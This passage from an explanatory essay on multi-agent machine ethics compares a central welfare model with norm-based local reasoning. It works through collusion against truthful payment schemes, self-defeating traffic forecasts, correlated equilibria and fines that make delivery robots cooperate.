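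But the method fails if people lie together. Suppose two people have Caro's numbers instead of one. The honest totals are 21 for X, 20 for Y and 16 for Z. If both claim Y is worth 20 to them, Y wins, and it would still win if either dropped out. Neither person's report changes the result on its own, so neither person pays anything. Each gains 2, while Ana and Ben lose 5 in total.

Payments also measure welfare accurately only if money is worth the same to everyone. A poor person may offer little to avoid a serious harm, so the total reflects ability to pay as well as welfare. Honesty is guaranteed only when the exact best outcome is found, and the approximations that make a large model manageable can give people a reason to lie again. Payments also cannot get a report from someone who is unable to make one, such as a patient with advanced dementia.

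Watching what people do is another way to learn their values. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, recommend it because answers to hypothetical trolley problems do not predict how people behave in real life. They think asking people directly which values they prefer is likely to be futile. That claim seems too strong, since a resident can probably say whether night-time noise is a problem. But they also point out that preferences depend on context. In their example, Charlie, who is visually impaired, wants his agent to share pictures of his surroundings with friends when he travels alone, but not when he is with a friend he trusts. A questionnaire that asked him to rank safety and privacy once would not capture this difference.

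### When a recommendation changes behaviour

A forecast can become false because people act on it. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two roads. The main road takes 10 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for each car on it, and the back road takes 20 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for each car. Yesterday 80 drivers took the main road, which took 26 minutes, while the back road took 24. If a model recommends the back road to everyone and all 100 drivers follow the advice, the journey takes 40 minutes.

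To give advice that stays true, the model must find a forecast that still holds after people respond to it. If it tells 75 drivers to take the main road and 25 to take the back road, both journeys take 25 minutes and no driver gains by ignoring the advice. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point. Chen and colleagues' proof implies that finding fixed points is, in general, about as hard as finding Nash equilibria, so this feedback makes the computing problem harder.

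Stable advice may not be the best advice. Total travel time is lowest when 63 drivers take the main road and 37 take the back road, averaging 24.4 minutes per driver. But each driver on the back road then spends 27.4 minutes and could save 4.6 minutes by switching to the main road. This split would last only if the drivers cared about total travel time or someone enforced the plan.

Sometimes any definite forecast would become wrong once published. If a security firm announces which of two doors it expects a burglar to use, and will therefore guard, the burglar will use the other one. Stenseke cites a more general result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young that, in some situations where players don't know each other's payoffs, they cannot all act rationally on their beliefs and also have correct beliefs.

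Feedback can also be useful. A traffic light works because everyone can see it and, when others obey, nobody wants to drive into them. Game theorists call this pattern of recommendations a correlated equilibrium. On the delivery street, two robots that give the other parties' payoffs a weight of 1/4 could let a public coin toss decide each morning which of them goes fast. Neither gains by disobeying, because each does best by doing the opposite of the other. Over time each averages 3.5, instead of one always getting 6 and the other 1.

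A correlated equilibrium is also easier to compute. Given the full payoff table, a standard method finds one in reasonable time for any number of players, but finding the best one is usually NP-hard when the game is described more compactly. The drivers or robots must also trust whoever sends the signal.

### Treating the whole society as the ethical unit

Murukannaiah and colleagues argue that the ethical unit should be a sociotechnical system rather than a single model that makes every decision. Such a system is a society of people, organisations and the machines that act for them. It has no central program and exists through its members' interactions. Norms regulate these interactions by setting out what members in one role may legitimately expect from those in another, and what follows if they don't get it.

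Each agent has its own picture of the norms, the situation, and the goals and values of its user and the other people involved. For example, a phone's agent that always puts safety above privacy may ring aloud during a meeting when a relative calls, and other people's agents may then penalise it. An agent could also build up something like guilt whenever it acts against another person's values, and avoid acts that would add to it.

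*Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) argues that norms give agents a workable basis for decisions. Using norms reduces the computing needed when agents choose. If 1,000 robots each check four acts against a list of norms, they make 4,000 checks in total, however many joint actions are possible. But somebody must first work out which norms lead to good results when many agents follow them.

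The evidence for this approach is thin. Murukannaiah and colleagues propose a research programme rather than a finished system. Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues (2020) report that results from norm-aware agents stayed stable across societies of different sizes and degrees of connectedness. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that some earlier work assumes a central authority, which may not be feasible everywhere. It describes PriNE, a design in which each agent combines several ethical principles when making its own decisions. Societies of these agents were fairer and more sustainable than societies whose agents used one principle, but only in a simulation of berry harvesting.

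### What each approach gives up

A central model makes most sense when there are few decision-makers, one organisation controls them, and the best act for each depends heavily on what the others do. Six warehouse robots with three acts each have only 729 joint actions, so a program can compare them all. A central model can make Whiff and Poof both push, and it can detect when many small harms add up to a large one. It can also count someone like resident C directly.

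The drawbacks of using one model grow with the number of agents it covers. The model has to collect private information from people who may have reasons to lie, and an error in its values affects everyone at once. If it breaks down, every agent may lose the model's guidance. Whoever chooses the welfare function also gains power, and people who distrust that choice may refuse to follow the model's advice.

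Local reasoning suits a city where thousands of machines belong to different owners and come and go. Each agent can use details that no central model would have, and the others can carry on if one fails. Limited abilities can sometimes even help agents cooperate. Stenseke describes Abraham Neyman's result about players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. Perfect reasoners never cooperate because they work backwards from the last round, but players whose memories are too small to count the rounds can sustain cooperation.

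The drawback is that nobody may be looking for the best joint action, so Whiff and Poof can each follow sound local reasoning and stay at 6. Murukannaiah and colleagues accept that autonomous agents may violate any norm, and rely on norms to hold violators accountable. Accountability does not help when every robot keeps to its noise limit and the street is still unbearable. People who make no decisions are also at risk. When a patient is transferred between carers, in their example, the nurse and the physician make decisions but the patient usually does not. The patient's interests are safe only if somebody represented them when the norms were written.

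The two approaches can also be combined. A central model can help design the rules in advance, and the agents can then make their own choices. On the delivery street, a selfish robot gains at most 2 by going fast, so a fine of 2.5 makes going slow better whatever the other robot does, and the total rises from 4 to 13. The designer analyses the payoffs once, and the robots do not need to predict each other. Unlike a ban, the fine would still let a robot carrying urgent medicine go fast, but a rich owner could also pay it without an urgent reason.
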